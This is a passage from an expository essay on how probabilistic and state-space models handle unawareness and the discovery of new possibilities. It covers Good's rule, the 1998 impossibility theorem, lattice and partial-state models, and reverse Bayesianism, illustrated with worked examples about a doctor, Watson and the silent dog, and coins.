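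The more serious difficulty is that the standard theory has no rule for refinement. De Canson distinguishes representing awareness growth from regulating it, and she argues only that the standard theory can represent it. She can describe the person's credences before and after hearing of short stories. But to get from one to the other, the person has to divide the probability of "neither" between "stories" and "something else again", which conditioning can't do. So even if every discovery is a refinement, Bayesians need a further principle to connect the old credences to the new ones, or must accept that nothing connects them.

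### Estimating the reserve from past surprises

In one setting, we can learn from experience both how much probability to reserve and how much to move. A naturalist catching butterflies wants to know whether the next one will belong to a species not yet in the collection. Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for such cases in 1838. I. J. Good published another in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, and in 1992 Sandy Zabell gave a justification for rules like De Morgan's.

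Good's rule estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If five of a doctor's 100 patients each had an illness that no other patient had, the probability that the next patient has a new illness is about 0.05. This is because if we treat each of the 100 in turn as the "next patient" and compare them with the other 99, the illness is new for exactly those five, or 5% of the time.

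A rule of De Morgan's type follows from three assumptions:

- The order in which the patients arrive makes no difference to the probabilities.
- The probability that the next illness is new depends only on the number of patients so far. Call it pₙ after n patients.
- If the next illness isn't new, each known illness has a probability proportional to the number of patients who have had it.

Take an illness that k of the first n − 1 patients had. The next patient might have this illness and the one after that a new illness, or the two might come the other way round. These cases differ only in order, so they are equally probable:

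(1 − pₙ₋₁) × k/(n − 1) × pₙ = pₙ₋₁ × (1 − pₙ) × k/n

Cancelling k and rearranging gives:

n × pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = (n − 1) × pₙ₋₁/(1 − pₙ₋₁)

The number of patients, n, times the odds that the next illness is new is therefore a constant, θ. The odds are θ/n, so the probability that the next illness is new is θ/(n + θ), and the probability that it is one k patients have already had is k/(n + θ).

If θ is 10 and the doctor has seen 55 patients with flu and 35 with colds, the rule gives the credences from the start of this section. Suppose patient 91 then has something new:

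| Next patient's illness | After 90 patients | After 91 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.550 | 0.545 |
| Cold | 0.350 | 0.347 |
| Same as patient 91 | not yet separate | 0.010 |
| Something new | 0.100 | 0.099 |

The discovery hardly reduces the reserve. The reserve shrinks as the doctor sees more patients, falling to 0.01 after 990, at the same rate whether or not they have new illnesses. Earman's problem, that later discoveries get ever smaller shares of a fixed reserve, therefore doesn't arise.

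The data also provide evidence about θ. If θ were 10, we would expect about 23 different illnesses among 90 patients, but the doctor has seen two. The expected number is two when θ is about 0.2, which makes the probability of a new illness about 0.002. If the doctor still wants to reserve 0.10, she needs some other reason, such as news of an outbreak nearby.

This may look like a counterexample to the proof that conditioning can't add possibilities. But the outcomes in this model are ways of grouping the patients by illness, and the modeler fixes all of them before the first patient arrives. Three patients can be grouped in five ways, with these probabilities if θ is 1:

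| Grouping | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three have the same illness | 1/3 |
| Only the first two share an illness | 1/6 |
| Only the first and third share one | 1/6 |
| Only the last two share one | 1/6 |
| All three have different illnesses | 1/6 |

Ten patients can be grouped by illness in 115,975 ways. The model already assigned a probability to the third patient's illness being different from those of the first two, and observing this new illness only rules out the groupings that put the third patient with either of the first two.

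The groupings don't describe the illnesses themselves. After patient 91, the doctor can ask how probable it is that the next patient has the same illness, but not whether it causes a rash or responds to antibiotics. Statisticians often add such features with a Dirichlet process mixture, a Bayesian nonparametric model. Each new kind of illness has its own features, such as a typical temperature and a chance of a rash, drawn at random from a distribution the modeler chose in advance. The model can group patients by their symptoms, with no limit on the number of kinds. It can therefore discover a disease with an unusual combination of temperature and rash, but can describe it only by features already in the records.

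The rule also depends on repeated sampling from a fairly stable source. Patients arriving at a clinic may be such a source, unless an epidemic makes the order of arrival matter. Scientific theories fit poorly, because physicists don't draw theories of gravity one after another from a population and count how many are new. A physicist in 1900 could have noted how often earlier theories had failed, but had no comparable sample from which to calculate the probability of a theory like Einstein's.

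## State spaces for an agent that is unaware of something

A catch-all suits a doctor who suspects that her list is incomplete, but often the gap has never crossed her mind. Economists have tried to model people in this position because unforeseen possibilities can upset contracts and trades. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes someone who is having a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid the planned driveway. This person doesn't know about the regulations, and doesn't know that they don't know, because the question has never occurred to them.

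Unawareness in this sense ends as soon as somebody raises the question. Dekel and colleagues also give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who did not foresee a disease like AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

### Knowledge as a set of states

Economists call outcomes states, and their usual model of knowledge goes back to a 1976 paper by the game theorist Robert Aumann. In each state ω, the agent considers certain states possible. Call this set P(ω). The agent knows an event E if E is true in all of them, so the event that the agent knows E is:

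K(E) = the set of states ω for which P(ω) lies inside E

Let ¬E be the set of states outside E. Then ¬K(E) is the event that the agent does not know E, and K¬K(E) is the event that the agent knows that she does not know it.

In Aumann's version, the sets P(ω) divide the state space into separate cells, and the agent always learns which cell she is in. Suppose a test tells a doctor whether a patient has flu, but can't distinguish a cold from a new disease. The cells are {flu} and {cold, new disease}. In the second cell, she doesn't know that the patient has the new disease. This is true in both states of the cell, so she also knows that she doesn't know. The same argument works for any event and any division into cells, so such an agent is never unaware of anything.

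### Watson and the silent dog

Some economists therefore tried overlapping possibility sets. Dekel and colleagues test this idea on a Sherlock Holmes story adapted from an example by the economist John Geanakoplos. In the story, a dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at an intruding dog. Holmes infers from the silence that there was no intruder, while Watson hears nothing unusual and draws no conclusion.

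| State | What happens | States Watson considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| a: human intruder | The dog barks | a |
| b: dog intruder | The cat howls | b |
| c: no intruder | Silence | a, b, c |

Watson knows {a}, the event of a human intruder, only in state a, so ¬K({a}) is {b, c}. In state b he knows that he doesn't know {a}, because he has heard the cat howl and so knows that the intruder is a dog. He lacks this second kind of knowledge in a and c, so ¬K¬K({a}) is {a, c}. State c is in both sets. Further rounds of "doesn't know that he doesn't know" alternate between the same two sets, so in state c Watson has no knowledge about {a} at any level. If U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E in this way, then U({a}) = {c}.

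A problem arises when we ask whether Watson is aware of his own unawareness of {a}, which is the event {c}. None of his possibility sets lies inside {c}, so he never knows {c}, and ¬K({c}) is the whole state space Ω. He knows Ω in every state, so he always knows that he doesn't know {c}, and U({c}) is empty. In state c, Watson is therefore unaware of a human intruder yet aware that he is unaware of one.

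Dekel and colleagues allow that people may know there is something they are unaware of, but find it unreasonable that someone could be aware of exactly which thing it is. Part of the problem is that "there was no intruder" and "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" are the same set, {c}, so in this model Watson can't think about one without thinking about the other.

### Three axioms and a short proof

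The difficulty is not peculiar to Watson. Dekel and colleagues let U be any rule that assigns to each event E the states where the agent is unaware of E, and ask only that it satisfy three axioms (⊆ means "lies inside"):

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) and U(E) ⊆ ¬K¬K(E). An agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she doesn't know it.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) is empty. The agent never knows that she is unaware of a particular event E.
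- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

The reasoning behind the second axiom is that knowing you were unaware of E would make you aware of it.

The proof applies the axioms in turn:

1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. By plausibility, applied to the event U(E), U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is Ω, and ¬K¬K(U(E)) is ¬K(Ω).

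Hence U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω). In any state where the agent is unaware of some event, she does not know Ω, the event that is true in every state. If she knows all tautologies, then K(Ω) = Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. U(E) is then empty for every E, and she is never unaware of anything.

Monotonicity is the rule that if E entails F, an agent who knows E also knows F. Even if we don't assume that an agent knows all tautologies, monotonicity implies that an agent who doesn't know Ω knows nothing, because every event entails Ω. A doctor unaware of one disease would then know nothing, even about flu.

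Monotonicity is a doubtful assumption for such an agent. "The patient has flu" entails "the patient has flu or the new disease", but a doctor who knows the first may never have considered the second. Dropping monotonicity does not help much, however. Dekel and colleagues replace both assumptions with a weaker one, that someone who is aware of an event knows some obvious tautology about it, such as "if the patient has flu, the patient has flu". In a standard model that tautology is again Ω, so an agent who doesn't know Ω is unaware of every event and, by plausibility, knows nothing.

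### Where omniscience comes in

"It is raining or it isn't" and "the patient has the new disease or doesn't" are both true in every state. A model that represents statements only as sets of states treats them as the same event, so anyone who knows the first knows the second. The proof of logical omniscience also relied on treating statements that are true in the same states as one event. The theorem uses this to show that, given the axioms, an agent who knows the tautologies cannot lack a concept.

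Dekel and colleagues trace the result to two assumptions. The first, which they call real states, is that every proposition is either true or false in each state and obvious tautologies are always true. The second, event sufficiency, is that whether an agent knows or is aware of a proposition depends only on the set of states in which it is true. They suggest giving up the first. A standard model uses the same states for the economist's description of the world and the agent's. If a doctor has never thought of a disease, the states she has in mind should leave it out, so that "the patient has the disease" is neither true nor false in them.

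### Lists of sentences

Ten years earlier, the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had in effect given up the second assumption. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes their model as having a single state space and two kinds of knowledge. An agent implicitly knows whatever is true in all the states she considers possible. She knows it explicitly only if she is also aware of it, and the modeler specifies which sentences she is aware of in each state. The doctor can be aware of the sentence "the patient has a cold or doesn't" but not of the corresponding sentence about the new disease, although both are true in every state.

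Fagin and Halpern were also concerned with logical omniscience. On one of their readings of awareness, an agent is aware of a sentence if she can work out whether it is true within a limit on time or memory. In the digit case, someone could then know implicitly that the digit is odd, because this follows from the axioms, without knowing it explicitly. That describes the ignorance correctly but doesn't supply a credence of one half. It also leaves the modeler to decide which sentences are beyond the agent, much as Hintikka's impossible worlds do.

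Economists have mostly preferred sets of states to sentences in a formal language, partly because few of them work with such languages. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) argues for returning to sentences. The two approaches are equivalent, by Stone's theorem, for one agent whose awareness never changes. But translating between languages is more natural than mapping one state space onto another when awareness grows or when two people differ in what they are aware of.

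### A lattice of state spaces

The model that economists most often apply keeps the sets but uses many state spaces at once. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, give each vocabulary its own space. With two facts, such as whether a patient has a fever and whether she has the new disease, there are four:

| Facts the space can describe | States |
|---|---|
| Fever and disease | "fever, disease"; "fever, no disease"; "no fever, disease"; "no fever, no disease" |
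| Fever | "fever"; "no fever" |
| Disease | "disease"; "no disease" |
| Neither | one blank state |

(In their own example, each state also records what the agent knows and is aware of.) A projection maps each state to its counterpart in a space with a poorer vocabulary by deleting whatever that vocabulary can't express. "Fever, disease" becomes "fever" in the second space and "disease" in the third. The spaces form a lattice when ordered by richness of vocabulary, meaning that any two have a smallest space at least as rich as both and a largest space no richer than either.

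An event consists of states in one space, plus all the states in richer spaces that project onto them. "The patient has a fever" therefore contains "fever", "fever, disease" and "fever, no disease". Its negation contains the three matching states with no fever. The other three of the nine states are in neither event because they don't specify whether the patient has a fever. The model gives up the real-states assumption by no longer defining an event's negation as all the other states.

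Now suppose the patient has both a fever and the disease. The doctor has taken the patient's temperature but has never thought of the disease. The true state is "fever, disease", but the only state she considers possible is "fever", which belongs to the poorer space.

- She knows that the patient has a fever, because "fever" belongs to that event.
- She does not know that the patient has the disease, because "fever" does not belong to that event.
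- She does not know that she doesn't know it. "The doctor does not know that the patient has the disease" is an event that starts in the disease-only space, so it contains only states that mention the disease, and "fever" is not one of them.

A second doctor, who has heard of the disease but has no test for it, considers both "fever, disease" and "fever, no disease" possible. She doesn't know whether the patient has it, and she knows that she doesn't know.

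The impossibility proof no longer implies that the first doctor knows nothing, because "the patient has the disease or doesn't" now contains only the six states that specify whether the patient has the disease. She fails to know this tautology, as the proof requires, but she still knows that the patient has a fever or doesn't, and that the patient has one. Heifetz and colleagues prove that their model satisfies all three axioms, with a separate version of the empty event for each vocabulary.

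The extra spaces are most useful when several people are involved. In another of their examples, the owner of a firm knows that it may face a lawsuit but has never thought of a possible innovation, while a potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The firm is worth 100 if neither happens. The owner sees only a reason it might be worth less and the buyer sees only a reason it might be worth more, so both can be happy to trade at 100. Standard theorems rule out this kind of speculation between people whose rationality is common knowledge. The lattice also provides states for what the buyer thinks the owner believes, which can't include anything about a lawsuit.

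The model has two limits in the disease case. First, it cannot represent a doctor who is certain that the patient has flu or a cold when the patient has neither. Every state in a richer space projects onto some state in each poorer space, so the doctor's coarse states cover all the possibilities, as in one of Savage's small worlds. The agents also know only truths and never rule out the coarse version of the true state. Learning of the disease therefore always refines the doctor's states. Second, somebody has to write down the richest space. An economist today can include AIDS in the model of a doctor who had never thought of it, but cannot include a disease that nobody has thought of yet.

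### What a question can teach

In *Information Structures with Unawareness*, Li (2008) builds a similar model from yes-or-no questions. Each full state contains an answer to every question, while the agent's own states contain answers only to the questions that have occurred to her. In Li's version of the Holmes story, Watson has noticed that the dog was silent but hasn't considered whether there was an intruder. His own space has a single state, which contains no answers. If someone asks him whether there could have been an intruder, the question adds the missing distinction to his space without giving him any fact about the night, and he immediately concludes from the silence that there was none.

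Information in this model therefore has two parts, the facts and the questions they help answer. For example, when a colleague asks whether an earlier patient might have had the new disease, a doctor may see the relevance of test results that have been in the file for months.

Li points out that such an agent is no longer logically omniscient, because she knows only the tautologies she is aware of. Even if every theorem counts as a tautology, Newton arguably did not know general relativity because he was unaware of it. Unawareness doesn't explain the digit case, because a person who wonders whether the digit is odd is already aware of the question, and Li's agent reasons perfectly about the questions she is aware of.

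### Whether every state must obey the axioms

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, deny that the 1998 theorem rules out standard state spaces. The theorem assumes that the axioms hold in every state. But a model may include some states only to describe what an agent fails to know, and nobody has argued that the axioms must hold in those states. Dekel and colleagues suggested letting "p or not p" fail in states that exist only in the agent's mind. Fritz and Lederman prefer to keep the laws of logic in every state and let the axioms fail in such states.

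They prove this is possible with a three-state model, and Watson's can illustrate it. Suppose he has the same possibility sets, but in a and c he is unaware of every event that contains a but not b, and is otherwise aware of everything. In state c, he is unaware of {a}. The event that he is unaware of {a} is {a, c}, which contains a but not b, so he is unaware of that too, and he doesn't know it. All three axioms therefore hold in c. Plausibility and KU introspection fail in a, because there he would know {a} while being unaware of it, and would know that he was unaware of it. The model can therefore describe Watson on a quiet night, but not what he thinks when a man has broken in.

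A different pair of axioms does cause trouble even in a single state. Many economists assume that someone aware of "not A" is aware of A, and that someone aware of "A and B" is aware of both A and B. Fritz and Lederman show that an agent who satisfies these axioms and is aware of at least one event E is aware of every event F. E is the same set as "E and Ω", so the agent is aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of the empty event, so she is also aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same set as "the empty event and F", so she is aware of F.

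They reject, at least for some kinds of awareness, the rule that anyone aware of "A and B" is also aware of A and of B. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" both express the empty event, and someone can think the first without having the concept of a black hole. The rule relies on dividing a sentence into its parts, but sentences with different parts can express the same set of states.

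Fritz and Lederman therefore distinguish three meanings of "aware": attending to something, having the concepts needed to think of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. Watson fails to attend to a possibility he understands, while the doctor faced with an undescribed disease lacks a concept. The digit case is closest to a failure of processing, since the person has the concepts and is attending to the question. Fritz and Lederman defend standard state spaces for attention and for concepts, but not for processing, which concerns sentences.

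In their positive proposal, the agent in each state divides the whole state space into cells and is aware of exactly the events made up of whole cells. A doctor whose cells are {flu} and {cold, new disease} is aware of "flu" and "not flu", but not of "new disease". This model is simpler than a lattice. It treats all unawareness as a failure to draw distinctions, so awareness can again grow only by dividing cells further.

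### Possibilities that leave things open

Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, keeps ordinary logic for events but allows incomplete possibilities. His simplest model of Watson has three possibilities. "Open" leaves it unsettled whether the dog barks, and "bark" and "silence" are the two ways of settling it. Watson is aware of all three in "bark" but only of "open" in "silence".

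To be aware of an event, an agent must be able to distinguish it from its negation, starting from any possibility she is aware of. In "silence", Watson is aware of "open" but not of "bark" or "silence", the two ways of filling it in, so he is unaware of the barking. "Watson is aware of the barking" is true only in "bark", so it is the same event as the barking. In "silence", he is therefore also unaware of his unawareness. He never knows that he is unaware of the barking, because in "bark" he is aware of it and in "silence" he is unaware of his unawareness.

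The second half of plausibility is the axiom that fails. Watson never knows that he is unaware of the barking, so "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the barking" is true in every state. It is therefore the event Ω, which he knows, just as he knows that it is raining or it isn't. By plausibility, he would then have to be aware of his own unawareness. Holliday replies that knowing Ω requires no thought about barking, even though an economist can mention barking when describing Ω. Similarly, someone can think of the number 12 without thinking of 7,907, even though 7,919 minus 7,907 is 12. Holliday therefore requires the second half of plausibility only for events E where ¬K(E) is not the whole of Ω. With that change, the agent can know Ω in every state and still be unaware of something.

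If Holliday is right, the link between omniscience and having every concept is weaker than the 1998 theorem suggests. His Watson knows the one necessary event, and is therefore logically omniscient about events, but is unaware of barking. The argument depends on a firm distinction between events and the sentences that express them, which Stalnaker also used to defend the standard theory of belief. It therefore takes the digit case no further than Stalnaker did. Holliday says that his agents reason perfectly about whatever they are aware of.

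Holliday's model handles mistaken beliefs better than the lattice does. Heifetz and colleagues, following Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini, define an agent as unaware of E when she doesn't know E and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. Suppose an investor mistakenly believes he knows that a firm is profitable, because he has never thought of the kind of fraud it is committing. He doesn't know that the firm is profitable, since it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. He therefore meets the definition of being unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about it. Holliday treats awareness separately from knowledge, so the investor can be aware of the profits, wrong about them, and unaware of the fraud. A doctor who is wrongly certain that her patient has flu or a cold could be in the same position.

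*Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2024) also tries to keep the standard space, but its model is more limited. It lets the set of states the agent considers possible be empty when the true state is one she can't conceive of, and adjusts the definition of knowledge to match. This avoids the contradiction. But in such a state the agent knows nothing and is unaware of every event, so the model can't describe a doctor who knows that her patient has a fever and has never thought of one particular disease.

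### Knowing that something is missing

The doctor with a catch-all knows that her list may be incomplete without knowing what it leaves out. Fritz and Lederman show that a standard space can represent this, using four states:

| True state | States she cannot tell apart in thought |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 |

In state 1, she considers all four states possible. In each of them there is some distinction she can't draw, so she knows that she is unaware of something. But there is no particular event that she knows she is unaware of. Any event either contains at least two of the states 2, 3 and 4 or leaves out at least two. If, for example, it contains both 3 and 4 or neither, she would be aware of it in state 2. Since she considers state 2 possible, she doesn't know that she is unaware of the event.

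Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, reaches a more pessimistic result by assuming only that knowledge is true and monotonic. He represents an agent's failure to know everything by ¬K(Ω). K¬K(Ω) lies inside ¬K(Ω) because knowledge is true, and inside K(Ω) because knowledge is monotonic. These two sets are disjoint, so K¬K(Ω) is empty. The agent can therefore never know that she is currently missing something, though she can learn later that she was. This holds for an agent whose ignorance shows up as a failure to know Ω. Fritz and Lederman's agent knows Ω throughout and lacks only distinctions, which seems closer to the situation of a doctor who expects medicine to describe new diseases.

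An agent who knows she is unaware of something may still not know what to do about it. In the model in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a buyer or employer designing a contract may suspect that she has overlooked some source of cost, but this doesn't change her choice because she can plan only for the events she is aware of.

### Adding credences

These are mainly models of knowledge, but one can add probabilities by giving the agent credences only in the events she is aware of. Li uses this to distinguish unawareness from a credence of 0. Charlie sometimes loses his hearing but has never thought of this possibility. He can think it likely to rain without having any credence in "it will rain and I have a hearing problem" or "it will rain and I don't". If he gave both of these a credence of 0, he would have to give rain a credence of 0 too.

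Fritz and Lederman start with a probability function on all the events and let the agent use only the part covering the events she is attending to. When her attention widens, the function already assigns credences to the additional events. This is a reasonable model of Watson, who may have had an opinion about intruders before the night in question. It is much less reasonable for a doctor who has just heard of a new disease, since she had no earlier opinion about it.

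Li's model has no such store of credences, and Li notes that in principle Charlie may give the new events any probabilities once he becomes aware of them. The division of an old credence is therefore as open as it was for the two types of flu, and the new credences don't even have to add up to the old one. Reverse Bayesianism is an attempt to supply the missing rule by keeping the ratios between old credences fixed.

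## Reverse Bayesianism: keeping old ratios when new possibilities appear

A doctor with only flu and a cold on her list can make room for a new disease by lowering flu from 0.6 to 0.54 and a cold from 0.4 to 0.36. Flu is then still one and a half times as probable as a cold. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2013, propose that an agent should always keep such ratios. If P gives the credences before the discovery and P⁺ the credences after it, then for any two old possibilities A and B that had positive probability:

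P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

If the new possibilities get a total probability of δ, the agent multiplies the probability of each old one by 1 − δ. In the doctor's case, δ is 0.10.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) explain the name in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. The doctor's move from her old credences to her new ones is a Bayesian update in reverse. If she then learned that the patient doesn't have the new disease, she would condition her new credences on "flu or cold", dividing 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.90, and get back her old credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

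### States built from acts and consequences

Karni and Vierø build states from the acts and consequences the agent knows about instead of starting from a fixed list, partly because of the 1998 theorem that standard state spaces rule out unawareness. They define a state as a complete assignment of consequences to acts. If a doctor can give either of two drugs, and each may cure the patient or fail, there are four states, from "both would cure" to "both would fail".

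Discoveries can change this model in three ways, two of which are expansion and refinement. Expansion happens when the doctor learns of a new consequence, such as a previously unknown side effect, which adds five states to the old four, for a total of nine. Refinement happens when she learns of a third drug that may also cure or fail, which splits each of the old states in two.

She may also learn that a familiar act can lead to a familiar consequence when she had thought it could not. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and about the disease, but not that one could lead to the other. Karni and Vierø treat such a discovery as a state with probability 0 becoming possible. Conditioning can never raise a probability of 0, but their rule can,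 by taking probability from the other states in proportion to their probabilities.

### Why the ratio stays fixed

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. At each stage, the agent maximizes expected utility. Its attitude to risk also stays the same, so it ranks lotteries with known prizes and known chances as it did before. (Other economists later proved that this assumption follows from the rest.)

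The most important assumption is awareness consistency. If two acts have the same result in every new state, the agent must rank them after the discovery as it did before. Savage's theory contains a similar principle, that a choice between two acts should not depend on states where they have the same result.

Two tickets show how this fixes the ratio. One pays $40 if the patient has flu, and the other pays $60 if the patient has a cold. At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, each is worth $24 on average, so a doctor who cares only about the average is indifferent between them. Neither ticket pays if the patient has the new disease, so by awareness consistency she must still be indifferent after hearing of it:

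40 × P⁺(flu) = 60 × P⁺(cold)

Flu must therefore remain one and a half times as probable as a cold. At 0.54 and 0.36, each ticket is worth $21.60.

A similar assumption covers refinement. The old possibilities already included everything, so each must keep its exact probability, shared among the finer possibilities it splits into. In an example from Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, you give a credence of 4/5 to your friend Jan's being on the left and 1/5 to her being on the right. Then you learn that people also differ along a second axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. The rule allows either of these divisions:

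| | Left-libertarian | Left-authoritarian | Right-libertarian | Right-authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Uneven | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

### How much the new possibility gets

The rule also allows the doctor to give the new disease a probability of 0.0001 or 0.99, as long as flu and a cold share the rest in the ratio three to two. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either. That is true, but an ordinary Bayesian chooses a prior only once, whereas a reverse Bayesian must choose a new probability at every discovery.

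Chakravarty and colleagues narrow the choice by assuming act independence, which means that the consequence of one act is statistically independent of the consequences of the others. Suppose the doctor learns that the first drug causes the new side effect in 10% of patients and the second causes it in 20%. The probability that both drugs would cause it in the same patient could be anything from 0 to 0.10. Under act independence, there is only one answer for each case:

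| Which drugs would cause the side effect | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.02 |
| Only the first | 0.08 |
| Only the second | 0.18 |
| Neither (the four old states) | 0.72 |

The old states share the 0.72 in their old proportions. The 0.08 splits in the ratio of the second drug's old chances of curing and failing, and the 0.18 in the ratio of the first drug's. The same method would give you credences in Jan's case if you learned that a quarter of people are libertarian and took the two axes to be independent. The four credences would be 0.20, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.15, in the order of the earlier table.

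Acts are often not independent. In an example from Chakravarty and colleagues, the risks of catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. The agent then also needs to know the correlations. Even when acts are independent, the calculation requires the 10% and the 20%, which Chakravarty and colleagues assume the agent learns as part of the discovery. But a doctor who has only just heard of a side effect may have no idea how common it is.

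### Discoveries that change the old ratio

Karni and Vierø have themselves relaxed the rule for discoveries that rule out an old state. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) describe an injured athlete considering a painkiller. Without it, he is sure he will be fit next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of being fit next month and will otherwise be fit next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive, so if he takes it, he might never compete again and certainly won't be fit next month.

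The discovery adds one state and eliminates another, so the ratio between the two old states can't stay at one to one. In the revised theory, ratios stay fixed only among states that the agent considers possible both before and after the discovery. Only one state meets that condition here, so the rule doesn't constrain the athlete's new credences.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that a ratio can reasonably change even when nothing has been ruled out. In one of their examples, you know that tonight's film is either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. You then realize that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which you associate with thrillers. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose you started with 0.5 for each genre and now have these credences:

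| | Thriller | Comedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy language | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Difficult language | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |

You have only refined your possibilities, so the rule requires you to keep the probability of each genre at 0.5. But it seems reasonable to now give "thriller" a higher probability.

A defender might answer that you already knew what the owner was like and should have expected a thriller all along, so you are only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had most of what you needed for the inference but lacked, until then, the concept of language as something that could make a film difficult. Another defence is that you change your beliefs in two stages, first adding the new possibilities while keeping the old ratio, and then revising the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between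 the two stages to cause the revision.

The old ratio can also change in the disease case. Suppose the doctor's credences came from 100 earlier patients, 60 with flu and 40 with colds. If the new disease closely resembles flu, she may conclude that ten of the 60 really had the new disease. Her credences should then be 0.5 for flu, 0.4 for a cold and 0.1 for the new disease. The ratio of flu to colds has fallen from 3:2 to 5:4 because she has reclassified ten of the flu cases.

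### Two cases with the same numbers

Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) gives two examples that make the rule hard to repair. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and give credence 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also give 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

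In the second example, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you assign a probability of 0.5 to each of heads, tails and "lion". You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

If every old ratio stayed fixed, "tenant" would remain exactly as probable as "Bob", and the other tenant would get 0. For the same reason, Stonehenge would also get 0. Suppose that you want to give each of the new possibilities 0.2. These are the natural results:

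| Example | First old possibility | Second old possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord 0.4 | Bob 0.4 | Other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.3 | Stonehenge 0.2 |

In the shower example, the landlord and Bob stay equally probable, and "tenant" rises to 0.6. In the coin example, heads and tails stay equally probable, and only "lion" falls. Keeping heads equal to "lion" would lower heads to 0.4, even though finding out about an engraving is no reason to think a fair coin is biased towards tails.

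The credences before the discovery were the same in both cases, and the old and new possibilities are related in the same way, so no rule based only on these features can give both results. Steele and Stefánsson had suggested keeping a ratio only when the new possibilities are irrelevant to the comparison. Mahtani shows that this works for the shower but gives the wrong result for the coin. "Stonehenge" is incompatible with both heads and "lion", so by their test it is irrelevant to that pair, and the ratio of heads to "lion" must stay fixed.

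Mahtani thinks that in the two cases you already had different attitudes towards possibilities you hadn't consciously considered. Suppose the singer shouts something that reveals he is another tenant. You will be only mildly surprised if this is your first visit to what looks like shared housing, but astonished if you are a close friend who has often stayed in the cosy flat and never heard of a third resident. Mahtani argues that these reactions reflect different earlier attitudes, even though you had never thought of another tenant.

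This account works well for possibilities that someone could easily have thought of, but Mahtani doesn't try to extend it to radically new concepts. It is hard to see what attitude a doctor could have had towards a disease before anyone had described it.

She also points out that people often change their credences without new evidence or new possibilities, for instance when a philosopher notices how three familiar propositions are related. Similarly, in the digit case, someone can go from a credence of one half to certainty just by calculating. A Bayesian who allows such changes can't object to a change in an old ratio merely because no new evidence prompted it.

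### Whether anything has to stay fixed

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), the philosopher Richard Bradley defends fixed ratios as the most conservative response to a discovery. He argues that if you find your categories were too coarse, you have no reason to change your opinions about the coarse categories themselves. If a new possibility lies outside the old ones, he thinks you should keep your opinions about how likely the old ones are relative to each other. He bases this on the rigidity of conditional probabilities, which Jeffrey's rule also requires. Rigidity here means that your new credences, conditional on the old possibilities, should equal your old credences.

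Steele and Stefánsson distinguish this conditional principle from the rule about ratios. In another of their examples, your partner has told you she is working late, and you see her entering your best friend's house. You consider two explanations, an affair (0.8) and a friendly visit (0.2). Someone then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for you, and you give this a credence of 0.5. If you keep your old opinions conditional on there being no party, you now give an affair 0.4 and an ordinary friendly visit 0.1. But "they are just friends" is also true if they are planning a party, so its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

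An affair was four times as probable as mere friendship, and now it is less probable. Bradley's conditional principle still holds, and so does Karni and Vierø's rule if we apply it only to the mutually exclusive explanations of the visit. A defender could therefore restrict the rule to such cases. This restriction doesn't help with the film, because the old possibilities already covered everything. The conditional principle then requires every old credence to stay the same, but your credence in a thriller rose.

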